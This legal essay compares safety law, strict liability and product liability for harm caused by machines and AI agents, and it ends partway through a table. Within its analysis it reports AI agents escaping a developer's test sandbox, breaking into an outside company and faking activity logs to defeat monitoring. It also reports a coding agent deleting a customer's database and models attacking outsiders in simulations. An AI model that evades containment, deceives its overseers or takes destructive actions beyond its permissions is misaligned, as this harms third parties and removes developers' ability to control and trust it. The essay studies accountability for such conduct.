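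Trains were worth far more than carts, so they could attract much larger deodands, the forfeits charged on objects that had caused a death. On Christmas Eve 1841, a Great Western train ran into a landslip near Reading, and nine passengers died. A jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and wagons. A government inspector then cleared the company of blame, and it got the deodand overturned on technical grounds. Parliament abolished deodands in August 1846. In the same month it gave bereaved relatives a right to damages, but only if they could prove that a person's wrongful act or neglect had caused the death.

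### The duty to fence machinery

By then Parliament had also begun to require the people in charge of machines to take precautions before anyone got hurt. An Act of 1844 required factory owners to fence certain machinery, and from 1937 they had to fence every dangerous part securely. An owner who failed to do so committed an offence, and an injured worker could also sue.

In *John Summers v Frost* (1955), the House of Lords read this duty as absolute. Frost, a maintenance fitter at a steelworks, was grinding a piece of metal when his thumb touched the wheel. A hood covered most of the wheel but left a gap for the work. The company argued that nobody could use a grinding wheel that was completely fenced. The Lords still held the company liable, because the Act made no exception for machines that fencing would make useless. Taken literally, the ruling made ordinary grinding wheels unlawful,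 and in 1970 the government issued special regulations for them.

An absolute duty is easy to enforce, but sometimes even a careful owner can comply only by giving up the machine.

### The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974

Britain's main workplace safety statute, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, gives careful employers a defence. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health and safety of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 imposes a similar duty towards other people the business may put at risk, such as visitors and neighbours. An employer who breaches either duty commits a crime, regardless of intent.

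The prosecution must first prove that the employer exposed someone to a risk. Section 40 then requires the employer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, as CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden* explains. The employer needs to show only that this is more likely than not.

In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords settled how much the prosecution has to prove. According to SHP's *Lords' ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008), the case arose from the death of Shaun Riley in January 2003, when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody established exactly why it tipped over. CMS's *R v Chargot* reports that he had no seat belt on, that he had been given no training or helmet, and that nobody had assessed the risks. The defendants, two companies and a director, argued that prosecutors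 should have to identify what each of them had done wrong.

The Lords disagreed and upheld the convictions. LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008) summarises the ruling as requiring prosecutors to prove only that the defendant failed to achieve the safe result the Act requires, though they must give the defendant fair notice of the case. Directors are guilty under section 37 if the company's offence results from their consent, connivance or neglect. The director was fined £75,000 and ordered to pay £100,000 in costs.

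The prosecution does not need to prove an injury. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees because the museum's cooling towers could have spread the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease, even though nobody had proved that a passer-by breathed them in. But the risk must be real, and in 2008 the same court quashed the conviction of a headmaster whose three-year-old pupil had jumped from playground steps and later died. A commentary on Casemine cites that decision to show that the Act covers material risks, not trivial or fanciful ones.

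"Reasonably practicable" is a stricter standard than the Hand formula, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose the mail-order company could protect its warehouse staff from the robots with barriers that cost £25,000 and prevent £10,000 of expected harm each year. The Hand formula would allow it to leave them out, but under the 1974 Act it would have to prove that a cost of two and a half times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. It might well fail, since Britain's safety regulator has suggested that spending up to three times the benefit can be right for risks to workers.

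Section 40's reversal of the burden of proof is in tension with the presumption of innocence. CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* describes a Crown Court ruling that the employer had only to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), and the Lords approved the full reversal in *Chargot*. *Don't mention rights* (2008) quotes Lord Hope's starting point that no rule of thumb can show whether such a reversal is justified. The courts reasoned that employers choose to run the business and know better than prosecutors what else they could have done.

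The court in *Davies* also relied on the fact that nobody could go to prison for this kind of breach. Parliament removed that reason in 2008 by introducing prison sentences of up to two years. The reversed burden is therefore harder to justify today when the defendant is an individual employer rather than a company.

### The American rules

In the United States, the government has to prove more. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to follow detailed safety standards. Where no standard applies, its general duty clause requires them to keep the workplace free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces both duties through citations, which carry civil penalties.

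An American workplace safety citation is closer to a finding of negligence than to strict liability. To uphold a citation for breaking a standard, OSHA must show that the standard applied, that the employer did not meet it, that employees had access to the danger, and that the employer knew of the violation or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. A supervisor's knowledge usually counts as the employer's. Under the general duty clause, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. An employer has a defence if a worker broke a safety rule that the employer had taught and enforced.

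The US Act also protects only employees. Section 3 of the British Act would cover the visitor whose leg the warehouse robot broke, but OSHA could act only if the robots had endangered the staff too.

An employer commits a crime if it wilfully violates a standard and the violation causes an employee's death. "Wilfully" means the employer knew it was breaking the rule or was plainly indifferent to it. The employer need not have wanted or expected anyone to die. The maximum prison sentence for a first offence is six months.

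An employer does not commit this federal offence by breaching the general duty clause alone. OSHA has no standard written specifically for robots, so if a robot kills a worker in a way that no general standard covers, the employer has not committed the offence, even if its managers clearly saw the danger.

### The robot death at Ajin USA

Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, operated machines at Ajin USA's car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. When a sensor fault stopped the assembly line on 18 June 2016, she and three co-workers went into an enclosed robot cell to clear the fault. A robot restarted and crushed her, and she died of her injuries.

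A standard did cover this danger. Under a procedure called lockout/tagout, workers must cut and lock off a machine's power before they service it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, Ajin had written such procedures but knew that its supervisors had not effectively enforced them for at least two years. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells without locking off the power at least five times in front of supervisors, who did nothing. On two other occasions, supervisors themselves entered without locking off the power.

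OSHA cited Ajin in 2016. Staffing Industry Analysts reported 23 violations, 19 of them "egregious willful" failures to control the machines' power, and Safety News Alert reported a proposed penalty of $2.5 million. Ajin contested the citations for years. The U.S. Department of Labor (2023) later counted 51 violations, 48 of them wilful. It announced that a judge had upheld most of them on 10 February 2023 and that Ajin would pay more than $1.3 million.

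Ajin also pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the lockout standard, a violation that is only a misdemeanour (Insurance Journal, 2020). According to OSHA's *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies* (2020), the court on 9 November 2020 ordered Ajin to pay a fine of $500,000, the maximum, and $1 million to Elsea's estate. It also sentenced the company to three years' probation, during which an outside auditor would oversee a safety plan that included weekly inspections. The criminal fine was less than a fifth of the roughly $2.8 million that Ajin had to pay altogether.

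Ajin's offence was letting people into the cell with the power on, so it would not have helped to say, truthfully, that the robot did it and that nobody wanted Elsea hurt. Ajin had let people in this way several times in the previous 15 minutes without hurting anyone. OSHA could have cited Ajin for any of those entries, but only the death made the violation a crime. In Britain, each entry could have been an offence even if nobody was hurt.

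The evidence of wilfulness was also unusually strong because the supervisors were at the scene. If a company lets an AI agent work unattended with a token that can delete live data, there may be no supervisor present to see the danger.

### Corporate manslaughter

Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care. The breach is gross if the organisation's conduct falls far below what can reasonably be expected. Senior management's failings must be a substantial part of the breach. Prosecutors must prove all this beyond reasonable doubt, and the organisation does not have to prove anything.

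Parliament passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 because companies had been hard to convict of manslaughter. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open while the man who should have closed them was asleep, and 193 people died. The manslaughter prosecution of the ferry company collapsed in 1990 because no single senior person had been careless enough to be guilty. The Act lets a jury consider the failings of senior management as a whole.

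In 2011, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings became the first company convicted under the Act. Alexander Wright, a geologist, had died when an unsupported pit collapsed on him as he took soil samples. The court fined the company £385,000.

American prosecutors can use state homicide law instead. In 2020 Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty in California to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after a worn hook on one of its power lines broke and started a wildfire. The company admitted criminal negligence, although nobody there had wanted a fire.

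If a British firm let an AI system manage its factory and the system's schedule killed a worker, the firm could argue that no senior manager had made the fatal decision. That argument is weaker here than under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act, where an individual manager must be guilty of an offence. People decided to hand the factory over to the system, and a jury could find that decision itself a gross failure by senior management.

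### Why the law punishes without proof of intent

The US Supreme Court defended offences of this kind in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was president of a Buffalo company that repackaged and resold medicines. Some of the medicines broke federal rules on purity and labelling, and a jury convicted him without proof that he knew. The Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter admitted that this could punish someone who was otherwise innocent but stood "in responsible relation to a public danger". He thought it fairer to put that burden on people who could find out what they were selling than on helpless customers.

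*Morissette v. United States* (1952) limits which offences can do without intent. Joseph Morissette went deer hunting on a bombing range in Michigan, collected some rusting practice bombs that he thought the Air Force had abandoned, and sold them as scrap for $84. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for taking government property. It held that crimes derived from theft require a guilty mind even if the statute doesn't mention one.

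Justice Robert Jackson contrasted such crimes with "public welfare offenses", which typically concern dangerous goods or activities and carry light penalties, and for which a conviction does little harm to the offender's reputation. He added that the accused can usually prevent the violation with no more care than society may reasonably expect from someone in that position.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court applied this reasoning to John Park, the head of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats in the company's Baltimore warehouse, and found them again months after a warning. Park said that he had left the matter to dependable subordinates. The Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. It added that an executive who was "powerless" to do so would have a defence.

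Many legal philosophers object that it is unjust to convict people who did nothing wrong. H. L. A. Hart, for example, argued that the law should punish people only if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey it. A steelworks owner who needs a grinding wheel but cannot fence it completely has no such opportunity unless he gives up grinding. Jackson's point about light penalties is also less reassuring than it was in 1952, because directors in Britain can now go to prison for safety offences.

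The usual reply is that whoever runs a hazardous business controls the hazard. The employer chooses the machines, trains the staff, keeps the records and can stop work. That control is a good reason to give the employer a demanding duty, but it does not justify punishing an employer who has done everything within its control.

Canada's Supreme Court addressed this difficulty in *R v City of Sault Ste Marie* (1978), a case about a city whose waste contractor had polluted a creek. The court held that for most regulatory offences the accused can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care. The 1974 Act works similarly. A careful employer may still be unable to prove its care, for instance because a fire destroyed its training records. That could lead to some unjust convictions, but employers can reduce the risk by keeping good records, which they should be doing anyway.

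### Applying safety law to AI

Nothing in the 1974 Act limits it to older machines. If the warehouse robot broke the visitor's leg in Britain, prosecutors would not have to explain why it had turned into her aisle, just as nobody had to explain why Riley's truck tipped over. The company would have to prove that barriers, slower speeds or better sensors were not reasonably practicable. This rule suits AI systems because even their developers often can't explain a particular failure.

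The reversed burden of proof also gives deployers a reason to keep logs, because missing logs make it harder for them to prove they took precautions. When a prosecutor has to prove intent, missing logs can help the defendant.

Developers have duties too, because section 6 of the 1974 Act covers those who design, make or supply articles for use at work. In a case that reached the Court of Appeal in 2009, prosecutors charged one company over both how it ran its business and the machinery it had supplied (judgment published by the National Archives). A similar division of duties between users and developers would be fair for AI, since a firm like PocketOS can control what an agent has access to but not how the developer trained the model.

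The European Union regulates the design of machines more directly. Its Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Makers must show that a machine meets essential safety requirements before they sell it. An outside body must assess any safety function that relies on software whose behaviour changes through machine learning. The software must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must record data on its safety decisions, which the maker must keep for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. The Regulation would cover the warehouse robot but not a coding agent, because a machine under the Regulation must have moving parts.

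These laws are mostly about injury. The purposes of the 1974 Act, as quoted in a 2021 Court of Appeal judgment, are to secure people's health, safety and welfare at work and to protect others from risks to health or safety that arise from that work. Software can create such risks without physical contact with anyone.

| Could the rule apply? | A warehouse robot breaks a visitor's leg | An AI agent turns off a hospital ward's alarms for an hour, and nobody is hurt | AI agents copy a company's data |
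|---|---|---|---|
| UK 1974 Act | Yes | Yes, because patients were at risk | No |
| US workplace safety law | Only if the robots also endangered staff | No, because patients are not employees | No |
| UK corporate manslaughter | No, because nobody died | No, because nobody died | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, for the maker of an unsafe robot | No, because the agent is not part of a machine | No |

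The July intrusion belongs in the last column, because it put nobody's health at risk.

Lawmakers could write a digital equivalent of section 3. A deployer would commit an offence if it exposed other people's computers to a material risk of unauthorised access, unless it proved that it had taken every reasonably practicable precaution. In the July case, prosecutors could rely on the earlier escapes to show the risk, and would not have to prove what OpenAI's staff believed on 7 July. OpenAI would then have to prove that monitoring the tests was not reasonably practicable, which would be difficult because it already used monitors elsewhere.

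Deciding what counts as a material risk is difficult. Almost all software connected to the internet exposes other people to some danger, and a security firm that tests a hospital's network adds a little more. Factory inspectors can rely on detailed standards and more than a century of experience with accidents when they judge whether a machine is dangerous. AI companies and prosecutors have very little such guidance so far. Until they have more, it would be fairer to punish such an offence with fines on companies than with prison.

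### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is aimed at some of these dangers and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

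A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Property can be intangible, so damage to data may count, but a fall in a company's share price does not. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: helping someone to make or release a weapon of mass destruction; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

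This last phrase lets the legislature describe a machine's conduct without deciding whether machines can commit crimes. But murder and theft have mental elements, so conduct alone can't show whether the description fits. For example, a nurse who turns off a ventilator by mistake is not a murderer. To apply the phrase to an AI agent that turned off a ventilator, someone would have to decide what the imaginary human had intended, perhaps from the agent's plan. This problem doesn't arise for cyberattacks, because the statute lists them separately.

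The answer matters little because the definition only identifies the risks that developers must plan for and report, and does not make anyone guilty of murder or theft. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and he does not have to prove that the developer intended any harm.

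### Why nobody had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". A developer must report any such incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

| Critical safety incident | The Hugging Face intrusion |
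|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers set by training), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | The harm was far below the thresholds |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

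The agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack, which is the kind of conduct SB 53 describes, but they did too little damage to qualify. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm.

Only the last kind could have required a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its elements in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and found each uncertain. The agents might have been deceiving OpenAI, or just using every available means to solve the task. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. Arnold and Llerena considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to establish, because the intrusion caused limited financial loss and no injuries.

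KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the law's exception for tests when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and it applies to only one of the four kinds of incident.

The state nevertheless decided that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. His view was reasonable given what was public then. It became harder to defend later in August, when outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. The state could still argue that the faked logs did not show a materially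 greater risk of catastrophe. Mission Local adds that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The attorney general could investigate compliance even without a reportable incident, because a developer's framework must cover risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get round oversight. If OpenAI broke its published framework in July, it could face a penalty even though it did not have to report the intrusion.

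The public would have learned nothing directly from a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The report only had to include the date, a short description, why the incident qualified, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures were much more detailed.

SB 53 is still unusual for a safety law. British employers must report certain near misses, such as a crane collapse that injures nobody, because a similar accident could injure someone. Arnold and Llerena similarly recommend that developers report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was harmed.

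Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for conduct such as breaking into computers. One expert cited in the article noted that this could also hinder smaller competitors, which would find the safeguards harder to afford. That is a reason to limit the duty to the most capable models, as SB 53 already does.

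Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53's general approach. The law lets companies design and publish their own precautions, because they understand the technology best, while the state gathers evidence and checks their claims. If lawmakers imposed detailed rules too early, they might entrench bad ones. But Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

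*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom gave the order on 18 September. The resulting recommendations appear in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November. They would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents and prepare verified ways to shut down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

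Under SB 53, a developer can avoid breaking its framework by promising little in it. State standards would close that gap. Ajin had its own lockout procedures, but it pleaded guilty to violating the federal standard. If only its own procedures had been binding, it could have made its conduct lawful by rewriting them to let workers into the cell with the power on.

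## Compensation without fault

A safety prosecution can punish an employer, but the fine normally goes to the state, and an injured person needs money for treatment and lost wages. Several branches of civil law make a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless. A deployer sued under these rules gains little by arguing that the machine caused the harm, because the victim already has to prove that as part of the claim.

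### The workers' compensation bargain

For most of the nineteenth century, an injured worker in Britain or America had to prove that the employer was negligent. Even then the worker often lost, because courts gave employers three defences. An employer owed nothing if the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the accident, if the worker had knowingly accepted the danger, or if a fellow employee had caused it. The fellow-employee defence was an exception to vicarious liability and was especially harsh in large factories, where the careless person was usually another worker.

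Crystal Eastman, a lawyer who studied work deaths around Pittsburgh in 1906 and 1907, found that more than half the widows and families of married men killed at work received $100 or less from the employer. Employers also faced a risk, since a sympathetic jury occasionally awarded a very large sum. Many accidents were nobody's fault in particular. Fast machines and tired people produced a fairly steady number of injuries each year, even in well-run factories.

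Britain's Workmen's Compensation Act 1897 covered railways, mines, factories and some other dangerous work. An injured worker received half his earnings, up to £1 a week, if the accident arose "out of and in the course of" the job. He did not have to prove negligence, and his own carelessness did not matter unless it amounted to serious and wilful misconduct. He could sue a negligent employer instead, but could not collect twice.

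The American states set stricter terms. New York passed a compulsory compensation law in 1910, but the state's highest court struck it down on 24 March 1911, reasoning that it took money from employers who had done nothing wrong. The next day, a fire at the Triangle garment factory in Manhattan killed 146 people. Wisconsin's law took effect that May and was the first to survive, and most states followed within ten years. Under these laws, the worker typically receives medical costs and about two thirds of lost wages, but nothing for pain, and gives up the right to sue the employer for negligence. The employer gives up its defences and gets a predictable cost that it can insure. In 1917 the US Supreme Court upheld New York's second law, partly because each side gained something.

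The bargain made blame irrelevant to most payments for industrial accidents, without settling who was to blame. Lawyers argued instead about whether an injury was work-related and how badly it had disabled the worker. In the mail-order warehouse, an employee whose leg the robot broke would be paid without proving anything about the manager's conduct, while the visitor standing beside her would have to prove negligence. Fault still matters in some cases, because many states let workers sue an employer who injured them deliberately.

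The effect of workers' compensation on safety depended on who controlled the danger. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that American job death rates would be at least a fifth higher without it, because insurers charge many employers more after accidents. But Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose after states adopted it. Miners worked with little supervision and were paid by the ton, so much of their safety depended on their own care, and compensation reduced their financial loss from an injury.

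### The death of Robert Williams

Robert Williams, often described as the first person killed by a robot, died on 25 January 1979 at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The 25-year-old worker had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. An automated system normally retrieved them, but it had been malfunctioning. One of its robotic vehicles, weighing about a ton, struck him from behind and killed him. The vehicle kept operating for about half an hour before his colleagues found his body.

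Michigan's compensation law entitled his family to limited payments from Ford but barred them from suing it for negligence. That bar did not cover the robot's maker, a division of Litton Industries. The family sued Litton, arguing that it had designed the system without adequate protection, such as an alarm to warn workers that a vehicle was coming. In 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million. Michigan's Supreme Court later refused to make Ford reimburse Litton.

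Workers' compensation had therefore moved the argument about fault from the employer to the manufacturer. The family had to prove that Litton was careless, and Litton paid for an accident in a plant where Ford decided how people worked. A developer could be in the same position if its AI agent sent a forklift into one of the deployer's employees. The deployer would owe only the fixed benefits, and the injured worker's lawyers would look for a mistake by the developer.

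Workers' compensation pays nothing to outsiders such as Hugging Face. New Zealand has extended the idea beyond the workplace with a public scheme that has paid for most accidental injuries since 1974, whoever caused them. Victims have given up the right to sue for compensatory damages. The scheme would cover the warehouse visitor, but not a company whose data an agent had copied.

### Escaped water and frightened elephants

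In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), two mill owners hired contractors to build a reservoir. The contractors failed to seal old mine shafts underneath, and the water burst through them into a neighbour's mine. The mill owners had not been careless themselves, but the House of Lords held them liable. The judges' rule was that someone who keeps a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" does so at their own peril.

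Deven Desai, a professor of business law at Georgia Tech, argues in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that a victim's lawyer could use this line of law against a company that loses control of software meant to stay in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer or network. The comparison fits the July case well. OpenAI built an enclosure because it knew the agents inside could do damage, and they got out and harmed a third party.

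But English courts have narrowed the rule a great deal since 1868. The defendant must be using land in an extraordinary way, the dangerous thing must leave that land, and the claimant must have an interest in the land that it damages. In 2003 the Lords refused to apply the rule to a council whose leaking water pipe had washed away the ground under a gas main, because piping water to flats is an ordinary use of land. OpenAI's agents sent commands over a network and copied data. A judge would have to extend the rule beyond all of these limits to cover this, and would very likely decline.

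Liability for animals does not depend on the use of land. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for the harm it causes, however tame it is. The Act largely restated older law. In a 1957 case, a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured the woman inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but still made the circus pay.

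If the species is not dangerous, the victim generally has to show that the keeper knew that particular animal was dangerous in some way. American courts traditionally make the same distinction, and lawyers there sometimes say that a dog gets one free bite, though many states have replaced this rule with statutes that make owners liable even for a first bite.

A court or legislature would have to extend these rules to AI agents by analogy, and the result would depend on which animal it chose. If agents were treated like elephants, the deployer would have to pay from the first incident. If they were treated like dogs, PocketOS could argue that its coding agent had never deleted a customer's data before. OpenAI could not argue that its agents had never escaped, because its staff had seen them on the internet in May. It could argue that they had never been known to break into a stranger's computers,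 and the parties would again dispute how broadly to describe a tendency.

It is also unclear when two models should count as the same animal. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, some models tried to attack outsiders in a large share of samples and others almost never did, so a rule that treated all models as one dangerous species would be crude. But under the dog rule, a developer could release a new version every few months and claim each time not to have known it was dangerous. Lawmakers who borrowed that rule would need to treat what a developer knew about a model's predecessor as knowledge about the model itself.

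### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts developed *Rylands* into a rule about activities, such as blasting, that remain dangerous even when people do them carefully. The Second *Restatement of Torts* (1977) lists six factors for a judge to weigh. The table applies them to the July test and to a coding agent like the one at PocketOS.

| Factor | The July test | An ordinary coding agent |
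|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people, land or possessions | Disputed, because the likeliest harm was to data | Low for any one task |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Disputed, since the actual harm was limited but a worse target was possible | Usually no |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Disputed | No, because confirmations and backups remove most of it |
| The activity is uncommon | Yes, since few companies run such tests | No |
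| The place is unsuitable | Arguably, if the test had any route to the internet | No |
| The dangers outweigh the value to the community | Probably not, because the tests reveal dangerous abilities | No |

No single factor decides whether strict liability applies, but the most important is often whether care can remove the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), thousands of gallons of a toxic and flammable chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because the leak seemed to have resulted from somebody's carelessness, which negligence law could deal with.

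In the July case, the evidence that OpenAI could cheaply have added monitors supports a negligence claim but weakens the claim that the activity is abnormally dangerous, because it suggests that careful testing would have been safe enough. The claimant's best reply is that OpenAI's strongest models found new ways out of containment even after the company had strengthened it. A lawyer can plead both theories in one suit but might have trouble persuading the same jury of both.

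In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that judges applying today's law would hold AI makers strictly liable if the judges think the technology benefits society. Desai is more hopeful that strict liability would apply to agents that run out of control, since most people have no access to such systems and so they aren't common. Calo is surely right about the coding agents that companies buy by the thousand. The July test is a closer case, but a trial judge deciding it without precedent would probably prefer negligence to strict liability.

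A legislature could settle the matter by statute, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has drafted a model state bill to do so. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity and make its developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. According to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), it would never be a defence that a model "acted on its own". Deployers and ordinary software firms would not be liable. The bill would probably not cover an intrusion on the scale of July's either, since the theft of a few passwords and repositories does not amount to a catastrophe.

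### Defective products and the status of software

Strict liability for products is much more widely used than any of these rules. California's Supreme Court established it in *Greenman v. Yuba Power* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and hit a man in the head. He did not have to prove that the maker had been careless, only that the tool was defective and that the defect had injured him.

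American lawyers distinguish defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. Liability is truly strict for manufacturing defects, such as one badly cast screw in a batch of thousands. For a design defect, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which comes close to proving negligence. Almost any complaint about an AI agent is about its design, because every customer gets the same model.

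The claimant must also show that what caused the harm is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software might be one. Judges have since disagreed about whether software is a product.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead. As UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains, the court accepted that the app could be a product, and the claims rested on alleged defects in its design rather than on the ideas it expressed. For example, she complained that the app did not check users' ages. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no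 jury decided whether the design was defective.

The distinction between design and ideas should be easier to apply to agents than to chatbots, because an agent's maker could not plausibly describe deleting a database or switching off a patient's alarm as an idea.

Several bills would remove the doubt about software. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide, according to Senator Hawley's office. Deployers could be liable for misusing or modifying a system, but *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (National Law Review, 2025) notes that they could ask the court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that New Jersey's bill A5607 would make chatbot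 providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. The bill was still in committee in mid-November.

None of this would have helped Hugging Face, because product liability applies to things that a company has sold or otherwise supplied, and OpenAI was testing the models on its own premises. Hugging Face had not bought the models, but that alone would not have prevented a claim, since bystanders can sue over defective products. PocketOS was using a commercial product, but American courts generally confine strict product liability to injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, and leave lost business to contract law. Whether a deleted database counts as "property" for this purpose is unsettled.

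### The European directives

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and older ones stay under a 1985 directive. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must take into account the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The court can also presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. These presumptions address the common complaint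 that only the developer can find out what went wrong in an AI case.

Companies still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. A developer whose agent behaved in an unprecedented way would certainly try this defence, but could hardly use it for a break-in after the incidents of 2026.

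The Directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. If an agent sold in France next year wipes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of restoring them, but a car rental firm that loses its bookings cannot make a similar claim.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped the rental firm more. It still required fault, but it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses that suffer losses in Europe therefore still depend on national law, which mostly requires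 fault.

### Shavell's comparison of negligence and strict liability

Shavell's argument for strict liability, the best-known one in economics, concerns how often people do dangerous things. Negligence and strict liability can both give a company enough reason to take care, but only strict liability also gives it a reason to do less of an activity that stays dangerous when done carefully.

Suppose a developer is deciding how many test runs of an AI agent to carry out each month. Without monitoring, each run would cause $6,000 of expected harm to strangers. Monitoring costs $1,000 a run and reduces the expected harm to $3,000, so a reasonable company would monitor. Each additional run is worth less than the one before because it teaches the developer less.

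| Run | Value to the developer | Gain under negligence (value minus $1,000) | Gain under strict liability (value minus $4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 |
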